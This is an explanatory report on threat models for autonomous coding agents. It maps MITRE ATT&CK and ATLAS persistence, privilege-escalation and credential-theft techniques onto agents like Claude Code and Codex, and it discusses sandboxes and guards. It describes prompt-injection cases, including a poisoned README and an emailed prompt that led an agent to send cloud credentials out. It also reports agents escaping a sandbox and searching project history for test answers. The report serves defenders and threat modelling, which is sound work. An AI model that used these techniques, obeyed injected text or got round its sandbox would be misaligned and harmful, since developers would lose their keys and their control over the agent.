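# Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Credential Theft in Threat Models of Autonomous Coding Agents

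## What a coding agent can reach on a developer's machine

A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, edits code and runs commands on a computer to complete a software task that a developer describes in ordinary language. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. A coding agent needs much the same access to the computer as the developer has, which is why security teams have started to write threat models for it. A threat model describes who or what could harm a system, what they could reach, and what would stop them.

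In computer security, persistence means keeping access or influence after a session ends, the machine restarts or a password changes. Privilege escalation means gaining more rights than one was given. Credential access means obtaining someone else's passwords, keys or tokens (strings that let a program use an account without a password). Human intruders do these things after breaking in, but a coding agent doesn't have to break in because the developer starts it on purpose.

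### How the agent works

The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The harness combines the developer's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the developer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds.

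In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a developer asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the sequence isn't fixed in advance, and what the agent reads affects what it does next.

All of this material ends up in the same prompt. Codex attaches a role to each item and ranks the roles by priority, with the system's and the developer's instructions above the user's. But the model learned to respect that order in training, which does not guarantee that it always will. Some of the text comes from agent configuration files, which are files of instructions, settings or tool definitions that an agent loads when it starts. Claude Code, for example, begins each session with an empty conversation but loads the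 project's instruction file and its own saved notes.

Many developers also connect tools that the agent's maker did not supply, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services and data. Codex's limits on file and network access cover only the command tool that Codex supplies, as Bolin points out, so MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

### The developer's account

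An operating system runs every program under a user's account and checks the program's requests against that account's rights. An agent started from a developer's terminal normally runs under the developer's account. As Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The operating system then treats the agent's commands the same as the developer's.

What that account reaches varies from one machine to the next, but on a working developer's computer it usually includes:

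- source code, both in the workspace (the project folder in which the agent is meant to work) and in any other projects on the disk, along with their history;
- private keys, which log the developer in to remote servers;
- cloud credentials, which can start, change or delete a company's servers and data;
- repository tokens, which allow a program to read and publish code under the developer's name;
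- browser sessions, if the developer has connected the agent to a browser that is already logged in to mail, chat or administration pages;
- build systems, the tools that fetch other people's packages and turn source code into the software that colleagues and customers run.

The last item differs from the others because a tampered build can harm everyone who installs it, whereas a stolen key harms its owner first.

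Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like a routine task. The employee ran it in Claude Code. In 24 of 25 runs of the prompt, the agent read the cloud credentials stored on the machine and sent them to an outside address. It needed no extra rights, because the account it ran under could already read the credentials file.

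Careful storage gives credentials only limited protection on a developer's machine. According to Anthropic's security documentation, Claude Code stores its own keys and tokens in the macOS Keychain where it can, and on Linux in a file that only the owner can open. This keeps out the machine's other users, but a program running as the owner passes the same check as the owner.

The user's account is usually not the administrator's, so an agent running under it still needs to escalate its privileges to change the operating system itself. On Mac and Linux, Claude Code won't start as administrator if the user has switched off its permission prompts. In manual mode, the agent's file tools also need the user's consent before they touch anything outside the folder where the agent started. Anthropic says this boundary is only a prompt, and that an approved command can write anywhere the user's account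 can.

An agent's reach changes considerably when it runs somewhere other than the developer's machine. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the agent works on a separate virtual machine, the developer's GitHub credentials stay on Anthropic's servers, and the virtual machine holds only a short-lived substitute. What an agent can reach therefore depends more on where it runs than on the model, and the same model with the same flaws could compromise a company's cloud account on one machine but do little damage on another.

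### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the dangers by source. The first is user misuse, in which the user directs the agent to do something harmful. The user can do this without malice, for example by running a destructive command they don't understand or by telling the agent to get round an annoying check. The second is model misbehaviour, in which the agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. The third is external attackers, who get at the agent through its tools, its files or the network.

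A misaligned agent takes harmful actions nobody asked for, either by overreaching on its task or by pursuing a goal of its own. A hijacked agent follows an outsider's instructions instead of its user's.

"Misaligned" is used broadly here and does not imply hostility. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and look through a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company doesn't expect more capable models to solve the problem, because they make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid.

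Attackers mostly hijack agents through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a charting library to a website, and the agent opens the library's README, the introductory page that comes with most software projects. Someone has added a paragraph telling AI agents to do something the developer never wanted. The agent follows it along with the installation instructions, and the developer may see only that the chart now works.

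A malware scan is little help in such a case, because the page contains only text, not a malicious program. Anthropic uses the example of a poisoned README to make the point that a company can thoroughly audit a connector (an add-on that brings in outside data) and still know nothing about the text that will come through it. The problem is also hard to find afterwards, because if the agent sent data out through a service it was allowed to use, the log will record a successful, authorised request.

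The three sources are sometimes hard to tell apart. In the exercise with the emailed prompt, the employee typed the instruction, so on a literal reading the agent obeyed its user. Anthropic classes the case as a direct prompt injection because the attacker's instructions arrived through the user. That seems the more useful reading, since the employee did not know what the prompt would do. Still, it can be hard even for a person with all the facts to decide whose instruction it was, and it is harder for a program that has only the text.

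### The catalogues

Security teams listing harmful actions can start with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour based on observed intrusions. It is published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes the catalogue's three levels. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, a technique is a documented way of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique.

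Credential Access, for instance, is a tactic, and MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) describes one technique under it, searching a compromised system for carelessly stored passwords and keys. Its sub-techniques include Credentials In Files and Private Keys. Each entry also lists real cases and ways to prevent and detect the behaviour. One case under Unsecured Credentials is a breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruder used Claude Code to look for credentials. By the definitions above, that agent was neither hijacked nor misaligned, because it did what its user, the attacker, told it to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses the same catalogue to classify a year of Anthropic's investigations into such misuse.

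The first public version of ATT&CK, released in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics and dealt mainly with Windows. The current version is version 20, released on October 13, 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), its Enterprise part, which covers company computers, networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, up from 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in the April release.

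MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is a companion to ATT&CK that catalogues attacks on and through AI systems. In its July 2026 release, 14 of the 16 tactics refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK. ATLAS now changes monthly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that one recent project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and widened its coverage of agents and language models.

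Applying ATT&CK to coding agents needs care because it describes external adversaries, and a misaligned agent is not external. ATT&CK's entries also come from what intruders have already done, so it may omit actions that only an agent would think of. The largest difficulty is that many of the techniques are usually innocent. Strom and colleagues give the example of looking up a computer's network settings, which intruders do and technicians do every day, and they warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist. Coding agents constantly take actions that are similarly ambiguous. Reading a settings file that happens to contain a password, for example, can be a catalogued technique or an ordinary step in fixing a bug. A match with ATT&CK therefore shows that an action could serve an attacker, but whether it did depends on who wanted it and what came next.

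### Sandboxes and guards

Developers of coding agents have two basic kinds of defence, sandboxes and guards. A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit what the agent's commands can read, write or contact. A guard checks an action and may stop or report it. It can be a person answering an approval prompt, a classifier (a model that labels actions as safe or unsafe) or a monitor that watches the agent's work.

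OpenAI makes the same distinction in its Codex documentation, where the sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. According to the University of Vermont's guidance for staff and students, Claude Code checks its permission rules itself before using a tool, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox. Any program started by a sandboxed command inherits the command's limits, so the command cannot avoid them by handing work to another program.

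A sandbox therefore works without anyone understanding what the agent is trying to do. A key that the sandbox puts out of reach stays there whether the user is careless, the model overreaches or the agent has been hijacked. However, the sandbox permits every action inside its boundary, whether harmful or not. Anthropic warns that a sandbox which lets the agent write to the project folder also lets it damage the code there, and an agent needs that permission to edit code.

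Anthropic's *Sandboxing* described Claude Code's built-in sandbox in May 2026 as limiting writes to the workspace by default but leaving nearly the whole computer readable. Under those settings, a command could not alter a private key, but it could read one unless the user had added a rule against reading it. The limit on network access then had to stop the command from sending the key elsewhere.

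A guard, whether a user or a classifier, can in principle tell the good edit from the bad one because it examines the action and perhaps the reasons for it. But it can make mistakes, and it has to be right every time. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts increased. A classifier doesn't have that problem, but it would have had nothing unusual to detect in the case of the emailed prompt, because the user entered the request themselves. The company concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped it.

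Coding agents often combine sandboxing with approval prompts. When a task needs something outside the sandbox, Codex asks for approval. Claude Code can also retry a blocked command outside its sandbox with the user's permission, unless the settings rule this out. If the user mistakenly approves a command, the sandbox no longer restricts that command.

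## Catalogued techniques for staying on a machine and gaining rights

Version 20 of ATT&CK lists 22 persistence techniques and 13 privilege-escalation techniques. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid built on that version, lists seven techniques under both categories. The categories overlap because operating systems offer many ways to start a program automatically, some of which, as MITRE notes in ATLAS, can also run it with elevated privileges.

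Strom and colleagues offer ATT&CK as a foundation for threat models, but its entries need some translation before they apply to a coding agent.

### From technique to agent

Applying a catalogued technique to a coding agent's threat model means determining what access it needs, whether the agent has that access by default, and what defenders would see if the agent used the technique.

Some techniques need only permission to write in the workspace, others need access to the developer's wider files, such as settings in the home folder, and the most intrusive need administrator rights. An agent started from a terminal normally has all the access below administrator level, plus whatever access the developer's credentials give to outside services. Here, "by default" means without a sandbox, because sandboxes differ in which access they remove.

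In ATT&CK, a data component is a kind of record that a computer or network can keep and that defenders would see, such as Scheduled Job Creation, File Modification or Process Creation. According to MITRE, version 20 has 106 data components for company systems, and 703 detection strategies, which describe the patterns of records that techniques tend to leave.

An intruder using the Power Settings technique (T1653) stops a computer from sleeping or shutting down so as not to lose access. An ordinary user can often change these settings, so an agent can too, and the change may appear in the records as a command or an altered setting. But a developer who leaves an agent working overnight also wants the computer to stay awake, so a record of the change does not make clear whether anything went wrong.

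### Ways of staying on the machine

Scheduled Task/Job (T1053) covers misuse of the schedulers built into every major operating system to run a program at a set time, long after the session that created the job has ended. Ordinary users can schedule jobs under their own accounts, so an agent can too, but creating a job that runs as administrator requires administrator rights. Defenders would see a new job in the records. Developers also ask agents to schedule jobs, such as nightly tests, so reviewers need to know what the agent was asked to do.

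The operating system starts a scheduled job, and the agent may not be running when it does. An approval prompt or a monitor that reads the agent's work may therefore be able to stop or flag the job only when the agent creates it.

Start-up and shell configuration is the largest family. It covers four techniques, Boot or Logon Initialization Scripts (T1037), Create or Modify System Process (T1543), Event Triggered Execution (T1546) and Boot or Logon Autostart Execution (T1547), which together have 42 sub-techniques. Some involve services that start with the computer, and most of these require administrator rights. Others involve the user's own settings. For example, the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, reads a settings file whenever a terminal opens, and any command added to that file runs each time.

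An agent can normally edit the developer's shell settings, even though they lie outside the workspace. File Modification records would show the change, but programming language installers routinely make similar changes, and an agent setting up a language has good reason to do so too. Defenders therefore learn more here from the content of the change than from knowing that it happened.

SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote computer, and a file in the user's home folder lists the keys that open the account. MITRE catalogues additions to this list as SSH Authorized Keys (T1098.004), a sub-technique of Account Manipulation. Whoever holds the private key matching an added entry can log in, even after the password changes. The user's own rights are enough to change the file. Few coding tasks call for adding a key, so an unexpected key deserves more suspicion than an unexpected scheduled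 job.

An added key would achieve little on many laptops, because they do not accept remote logins. It matters more on servers and on the cloud machines that some developers use. The same family includes Additional Cloud Credentials (T1098.001), where the intruder adds their own credentials to a cloud account. An agent that can use the developer's cloud credentials may have the rights to do this, and wiping the laptop would not remove the new access.

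In Compromise Host Software Binary (T1554), an intruder changes a program that the user will keep running. Changing programs shared by all users generally requires administrator access, but developers keep many of their tools in their own folders, where an agent can change them. A related technique, Implant Internal Image (T1525), targets the templates from which a company starts new containers or virtual machines. It requires write access to the company's template store, which some developers have, and it affects machines that the agent never touched.

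A malicious code editor extension runs every time the editor starts, as MITRE's *Software Extensions* (2025) explains under IDE Extensions (T1176.002). The entry describes how Mustang Panda, an espionage group, used a remote-access feature built into Visual Studio Code, and how TeamPCP compromised extensions for that editor and for the Open VSX marketplace. Installing an extension requires only the user's rights. The defences MITRE lists include an allow list for extensions and regular checks for unintended ones.

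MITRE's advice for detecting malicious extensions is poorly suited to coding agents. One of its patterns begins with an editor starting on a server or on a computer that no developer uses, but coding agents run on developers' computers, so this first clue is missing. The later clues are new files in the user's profile and connections to an extension marketplace, which a harmless installation also produces. MITRE warns that malicious extensions blend into normal work.

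For all these families, the account name in the records will be the developer's. Process Creation records often show which program started which, so defenders may be able to use them to tell the agent's commands from those the developer typed. But this only works if somebody keeps the records, and a small software team may well not.

Much of the rest of the persistence column has little to do with coding agents. Pre-OS Boot (T1542), which generally requires administrator rights, concerns software that runs before the operating system, and Office Application Startup (T1137) concerns office programs.

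### Ways of gaining rights

On many developers' computers, the user can run a command with full administrator rights after entering a password or clicking a prompt. Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism (T1548) covers misuse of the features that control this step, and MITRE divides it into six sub-techniques. Depending partly on its settings and the user's account, Windows may refuse the request or let a member of the local administrators' group approve it with a click. On Linux and macOS, sudo can remember a recently entered password for a while. One macOS feature lets a program such as an installer ask for administrator rights without checking that the program comes from a reputable source.

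These features assume that the person who answers knows which program is asking and why. That assumption is less safe with a coding agent, because the agent may legitimately need administrator's rights to install a database, and its user may have been approving requests all afternoon. To gain higher rights this way, the agent needs the developer's consent, or recent consent given for something else. It does not have this by default, but it works alongside someone who can grant it. Defenders would see a process start with higher rights, and might also see that the agent's program started it.

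Two of the six sub-techniques work differently. One involves the list macOS keeps of which programs may use the camera, record the screen or read protected files. An intruder who tampers with the list gains those permissions, but a command that an agent runs in a terminal often benefits from permissions the developer has already given the terminal, so the agent may not need to change the list. The other, Temporary Elevated Cloud Access (T1548.005), takes place away from the laptop. Many companies let staff request stronger cloud rights for a short time, and an agent with the developer's credentials may be able to make the same request. The cloud provider's logs are a better place than the laptop's to look for such a request.

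Version 20 of ATT&CK lists Valid Accounts (T1078) under Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Stealth, because an intruder with a working account gets in, stays in, gains rights and attracts little notice. The technique fits a coding agent less neatly, because the agent works under a valid account from its first command. It gains rights through this technique only if it switches to a different account with credentials it finds or receives.

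In ATLAS, MITRE counts an account as elevated access if it can reach a specific system or perform a specific function, whether or not it is an administrator's. An agent that was asked to fix a web page and ends up using the customer database account has escalated its privileges, even if nothing unusual appears in the laptop's own records.

Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) means using a flaw in software that runs with higher rights. The agent already has the required access because it can run programs. It also needs an unpatched flaw and the ability to exploit it, so this technique depends unusually heavily on the model's skill. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as finding and exploiting flaws nearly as well as the most skilled human researchers. A developer who is weeks behind on updates runs a larger risk with such a model than with a weaker one.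 The traces depend on the flaw, so they are less predictable than those of a scheduled job.

Escape to Host (T1611) applies when the agent works in a container, an isolated environment that shares the host computer's operating system kernel. An agent that escapes the container gains access to the host. This technique matters most to teams that already isolate their agents, because an agent running directly on a laptop is already on the host. Escaping usually requires a vulnerability or a container configured with more rights than it should have.

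ATLAS has its own Escape to Host entry, AML.T0105, which the online profile *MITRE Corporation* dates to February 2026. Human attackers who misuse AI seem to have asked for help with this technique fairly rarely. In the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, container escape was among the techniques that appeared notably rarely, and privilege escalation as a whole made up 2.4% of the recorded actions. Because those figures reflect what people asked Claude to do, they are a poor guide to what an agent might do when a container keeps it from finishing a task.

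### Entries written for agents

Three ATLAS entries have no close equivalent in the older catalogue, because they work by changing what the model reads.

AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) means placing material in an agent's context to influence its later behaviour. The material may sit in the current conversation or in notes the agent saves for future sessions. Saved notes are more serious for persistence because they remain after the session closes. An attacker needs a way to get text in front of the agent, which may then write the note itself. The agent needs no extra rights to do this, because saving notes is part of its job.

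MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0081) covers changes to the files and settings that tell an agent how to work. Examples include changing the agent's standing instructions, replacing its knowledge sources and altering the settings of connected tools. An attacker can also switch off a control that makes the agent wait for a person's approval. This resembles privilege escalation, although the operating system's permissions don't change.

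Some configuration files can make the agent's program run a command at a certain moment, much as older shell settings do. The newer technique uses an ordinary sentence that changes an agent's behaviour every time the agent loads it. Many of these files are in the workspace, so this family requires the least access of any listed here. Colleagues can also receive the files with the rest of the project. Attackers have already used them to persist and to spread between repositories, according to Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026).

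In AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), an attacker can change what an agent's tool does, or change the description the model uses to decide when and how to call it. The closest older case is a malicious editor extension, but a false description can mislead a model even if the tool's program is sound. The access an attacker needs depends on the tool, since some tools are files on the developer's machine and others run on a supplier's server that neither the developer nor the agent controls.

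MITRE added the context and configuration entries in October 2025 as part of a first set of 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents. It developed the set with Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents. MITRE added Tool Poisoning later.

Defenders have less help with these entries than with scheduled jobs. In D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, the page for Modify AI Agent Configuration links the technique to no files, processes or other objects that a defender could watch. Security companies have started to write rules anyway. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* raises an alert when an unexpected program changes an AI tool's settings, with exceptions for routine changes. The rule should help against ordinary malware, but it probably helps less when the agent makes the change, because defenders expect the agent's own program to change those settings.

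Elastic had to map its rule to existing ATT&CK entries, including Hijack Execution Flow (T1574) and Modify Authentication Process (T1556), neither of which describes an edited instruction file well. The rule also uses the tactic Defense Evasion, which ATT&CK version 20 replaced with Stealth and Defense Impairment.

ATLAS labels each technique by maturity. Feasible means researchers have shown that it works in a research setting, Demonstrated means it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and Realized means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter present the labels as a way to separate emerging threats from mature ones.

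A technique and its sub-techniques can have different labels. In the July 2026 release, MITRE labels Acquire Public AI Artifacts as Realized but its sub-technique Datasets only as Demonstrated. A label describes the evidence for a technique in general, not how likely a particular agent is to use it.

ATT&CK has no such labels, but its entries come from observed intrusions. The table's last column gives the evidence that people have used each family. For the ATT&CK rows, that evidence concerns human intruders and does not show that any coding agent has used these techniques.

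| Family | Access needed | Does an agent have it by default? | Maturity of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs (T1053) | User's account; administrator for system-wide jobs | Yes, for the user's own jobs | Observed intrusions |
| Start-up and shell configuration (T1037, T1543, T1546, T1547) | User's settings; administrator for most system services | Yes, for the user's own settings | Observed intrusions |
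| Added login keys (T1098.004) | User's home folder | Yes, but of use only if the machine accepts remote logins | Observed intrusions |
| Altered software (T1554) | Write access to the installed program | Often, for tools in the user's own folders | Observed intrusions |
| Editor extensions (T1176.002) | User's account | Yes | Observed intrusions, including two groups MITRE names |
| Elevation features (T1548) | Developer's consent, a recent approval or a weak setting | No, but the developer can grant it | Observed intrusions |
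| Valid accounts (T1078) | Working credentials | Yes, for the developer's account | Observed intrusions |
| Software flaws (T1068) | Ability to run programs, and an unfixed flaw | In part | Observed intrusions |
| Escape to host (T1611, AML.T0105) | A container with a flaw or excessive rights | Depends on the container | Observed intrusions |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | A way to put text before the agent | Yes, the agent can save notes itself | In ATLAS, so at least Feasible |
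| Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | Often only the workspace | Yes, for files in the workspace | Used by attackers, according to Tenable |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | The tool or its description | Only for tools stored locally | In ATLAS, so at least Feasible |

### How well the catalogue fits an agent

A coding agent doesn't need the Initial Access stage of an intrusion, and it can run commands from the start. It also begins most tasks by exploring the computer, which ATT&CK treats as a tactic called Discovery. Defenders who rely on catching intruders in these early stages lose that opportunity when the intruder is an agent. MITRE adds in ATLAS that AI agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, which makes them attractive to attackers who already have access to a system.

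Persistence also means something different for coding agents. The model usually runs on its maker's servers, so nothing done to the laptop keeps it running or shuts it down. But access for somebody, or influence over later sessions, can last on the laptop. If an outsider has hijacked the agent, the outsider benefits. A misaligned agent normally starts each session with an empty conversation, so a goal that arose in one session would carry over only if the agent left some trace of it where a later session would load it, such as a saved note or an instruction file. A goal that came from training would be present in every session anyway. Models that run on the developer's own hardware are an exception, since their files are on the machine.

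The best argument for mapping agent behavior to catalogued attack techniques is that the traces and remedies are the same. A scheduled job created by an agent leaves the same record as one created by a human intruder, and deleting it works equally well. Security teams already collect these records and know the remedies, so they would have to repeat much of this work if they made a separate list for agents.

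Some evidence suggests that the catalogue is broad enough. Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 actions from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Every action fitted somewhere in version 18 of ATT&CK. This evidence is limited because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail for the mapping and had ATT&CK in mind when they extracted the actions from written summaries. The accounts also belonged to people with harmful aims, so we can infer little from them about a misaligned model.

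In the same data, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used as many techniques (30). The group differed in having Claude Code link the stages of the attack and decide what to do next, with little human direction. ATT&CK had no technique number for this. Version 20 has since added Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699), both under Execution, and it also covers data theft through AI agents, as 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*. These additions describe attacks on or through an agent, but no technique under Execution, Persistence or Privilege Escalation describes an agent that plans a whole operation.

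A more basic objection is that a model may not have the same goals as an intruder. An intruder adds a login key because they expect to lose access. A coding agent regains access whenever the developer starts it, so it has much less use for a key. If it overreaches to finish a task, it is more likely to seek a permission it lacks or try to get past a check that blocks it. Anthropic's own observations provide a small test of this objection. A model that escaped its sandbox to complete a task fits Escape to Host tolerably well. A model that searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test fits none of the 28 techniques in the two columns, and it needed no rights beyond those it already had.

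The mapping is therefore more dependable for a hijacked agent, which serves a human attacker with the usual aims. For a misaligned agent, it still shows what is possible on the machine and which records to keep, but it is a poor guide to what the agent will try. Developers' accounts of how their own agents have misbehaved are a better guide to that.

*Prompt injection is not the new SQL injection* (Heaton, 2026) summarises a proposal by the security expert Bruce Schneier and colleagues to treat prompt injection as the start of a seven-stage attack that they call promptware. The proposal redefines privilege escalation as getting a model past its safety guardrails, and persistence as storing instructions in its long-term memory or in a database it uses. This covers agent memory better than ATT&CK does, but it also counts getting a model to drop a refusal as privilege escalation, even when the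 model's rights on the computer are unchanged. A security team that uses both schemes will have to specify which kind of escalation it means, because a software update may fix a flaw in the operating system but will not make the model's guardrails harder to bypass.

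## Catalogued techniques for obtaining credentials

ATT&CK has a separate tactic, Credential Access, for techniques that obtain the passwords, keys and tokens used in Valid Accounts. Some of these techniques, such as forging the tickets that Windows networks issue to logged-in users, mainly concern company networks. Nine families of techniques matter on a developer's own machine, and most of them require only an ordinary user's rights because the credentials belong to that user.

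### Files, keys and command history

Credentials In Files (T1552.001) is the broadest family. MITRE includes files where people save their own passwords, shared team credential stores, configuration files, and source code containing passwords. Cloud tools also often keep the user's credentials in a local file, and anyone who can read it may be able to log in with them. Depending on the file, the secret might give access to a test database or a company's whole cloud account. User rights are enough to read most of these files.

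MITRE adds environment variables to the list in ATLAS. These are named values that a program receives when it starts, and developers often use them to keep secrets out of files. An agent's commands normally inherit the variables of the terminal where the agent was started.

Malware already collects such credentials systematically. According to MITRE, a program used by TeamPCP, the group that compromised editor extensions, checks more than 50 file locations. A coding agent probably wouldn't need such a list, since a project's scripts and settings usually show where its credentials come from. MITRE advises companies to search for exposed passwords before an intruder does and to forbid storing passwords in files.

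Private Keys (T1552.004) covers keys that prove their owner's identity to a server, decrypt data or sign software. A program running with the user's rights can read most key files. MITRE records that the Rocke group used SSH keys from infected machines to spread its cryptocurrency-mining software through a network, and that Scattered Spider took code-signing certificates. A stolen signing key can do wider harm than a login key because it may let an attacker release software under the developer's name.

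Some keys also need a passphrase, so a copy of the file is not enough to log in. But many developers run a helper program that holds the unlocked key and uses it to log in on request, and an agent may be able to use the key through that program without reading it. MITRE recommends keeping keys on separate cryptographic hardware where possible. This makes a key much harder to copy, although a program on the same computer may still be able to use it.

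A shell usually saves the commands a user types, typically the last 1,000 on Linux and macOS. People often type passwords as part of a command, so attackers search this history for them, a technique MITRE lists as Shell History (T1552.003). A password found this way might open a database or a remote server. The history file belongs to the user, so an attacker needs only that user's rights to read it. The remedy is to configure the shell not to save sensitive commands. An agent can have an innocent reason to read the file, such as to see how the developer usually runs the tests.

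### Password stores, browser sessions and captured input

MITRE's *Credentials from Password Stores* (2020) describes technique T1555, the theft of credentials from places where people and programs deliberately keep passwords. These include the operating system's own store, browsers, password managers and cloud vaults, which supply secrets to programs on request. One store can contain nearly every password a person has. The macOS Keychain may also hold private keys, certificates and payment data.

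Whether user rights are enough to read a credential store depends on whether it is already open. The login password normally unlocks the main macOS keychain, so the keychain tends to be open while the user works, although macOS can still prompt the user before releasing an item to an unfamiliar program. MITRE suggests giving the keychain a password different from the login password. Password managers keep their contents in an encrypted database that a master password unlocks. MITRE's narrower entry on these programs, *Credentials from Password Stores* (2021), recommends locking them again after a short time, because readable passwords may remain in memory while the database is open.

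Access to a cloud vault depends on the rights of the cloud account, so an agent with the developer's cloud credentials can request any secret the developer can. MITRE advises companies to limit which accounts can query a vault and which secrets each account can obtain. Its suggested warning signs include bulk retrieval, which should work fairly well for agents too, since a single task rarely needs many secrets.

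In Steal Web Session Cookie (T1539), an attacker takes the cookie that a website gives the browser after a user logs in. The cookie is a small piece of data that identifies the session, and anyone who presents a copy can act as that user. In ATLAS, MITRE warns that a stolen cookie may get past multi-factor authentication, because the session has already passed that check. An attacker with only user rights can often reach the browser's files, although browsers may encrypt what they store. If the developer has connected the agent to a logged-in browser, the agent can use the session without copying the cookie.

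A stolen session can also lead to persistence. MITRE notes that a developer's or administrator's cookie may let the thief access an agent's control panel and change the agent's configuration.

OS Credential Dumping (T1003) takes credentials from the operating system's memory and protected files, and it usually requires more than ordinary user rights. Windows keeps the credentials of logged-in users in the memory of a security process, and MITRE says an administrator or the system's own account can read them. On Linux, only the administrator can normally read the file of hashed passwords. A successful intruder may obtain the credentials of everyone who has used the machine, including a company administrator who logged in to repair it.

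The memory of the developer's own programs can be easier to reach, depending on the system's settings. Reading it isn't always suspicious, because debuggers routinely do so and an agent may use one to investigate a crash.

Input Capture (T1056) can reveal secrets that the computer does not store, such as a master password. The intruder records what the user types or displays a convincing fake login window. An ordinary program can display a window, but recording keystrokes in other programs often requires extra permission and may take a long time to produce anything useful. It is simpler for a coding agent to ask the developer for a key. The developer may well paste it into the conversation, and the request would not look like keylogging.

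### Tokens and cloud machines

MITRE lists token theft as technique T1528, *Steal Application Access Token*. Tokens on a developer's machine typically give access to code repositories, package registries, cloud accounts and chat services. Build systems also hold tokens, because they log in to other services to test and deploy software. Reading the developer's own tokens usually requires only user rights, because the developer's tools have to load them.

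This family overlaps with Credentials In Files. An agent that copies a repository token from a settings file fits both T1552.001, which covers where the secret was stored, and T1528, which covers the type of secret. A security team that counts techniques will probably count some actions twice.

The Cloud Instance Metadata API technique (T1552.005) applies only when the agent runs on a virtual machine rented from a cloud provider. Most providers run a service that gives each virtual machine information about itself, which can include credentials for other resources. MITRE notes that anyone with access to the virtual machine can query this service, so an ordinary account is enough. The credentials have the permissions the company gave the machine, which may exceed the developer's. Companies can disable the service where they don't need it, or restrict it with a firewall on the machine. Moving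 an agent from a laptop to the cloud can therefore keep it away from the developer's personal keys but still expose it to the machine's credentials.

### Secrets in an agent's tools and documents

An agent that queries a database or manages cloud servers needs credentials for those services. MITRE notes in Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083) that people often keep these in the agent's configuration files for convenience, even though safer stores exist. Anyone who can read the file may be able to log in to the service directly and bypass the restrictions in the agent's tools. For example, if a tool only lets the agent read a database but logs in with a password that also permits changes, someone who obtains the password could change the database.

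AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) concerns secrets that an agent finds through its connected tools. MITRE mentions document stores, code repositories, email, Slack and note-taking programs. Zenity, which contributed to this entry, points out that agents often connect to document services such as SharePoint and OneDrive. An ordinary search may turn up a password that a colleague sent in a chat message two years ago. The agent needs only the access that the tool already has, and no special rights on the laptop.

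Many companies also let agents search internal documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Someone may load a document into the searchable collection without noticing that it contains a password. RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) covers attempts to retrieve such secrets through the model. In a related entry, MITRE observes that agents may have access to data that their users cannot open directly. A developer's agent could therefore obtain a password that the company never meant the developer to see.

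A RAG system can also return a secret that nobody was looking for. An agent that searches for instructions on connecting to a test server may receive a page that contains the server's password. A credential in an agent's prompt is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the agent or an attacker was looking for it.

MITRE labels all three entries Demonstrated.

### Why normal work looks like credential theft

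Many coding tasks require a credential, though few require a new login key. An agent may need a credential to fetch private code, test a program against a database, publish a package or deploy a website. A security team that raised an alert whenever an agent read a credential would soon have more alerts than it could investigate.

MITRE tries to reduce false alarms for the Credentials In Files technique by looking for a file read followed by use of the credential. One pattern is access to a local cloud credentials file followed by a switch to a cloud role (a set of permissions an account can take on temporarily). This is a sensible way to detect a human intruder, but an agent may produce the same two records during an ordinary deployment.

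Other patterns depend on an unusual user or program reading the file, and a coding agent that a team uses every day is not unusual. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1528* (2025) allows for service accounts that read tokens legitimately. A security team could treat its coding agents the same way, but the exception would also cover a hijacked agent.

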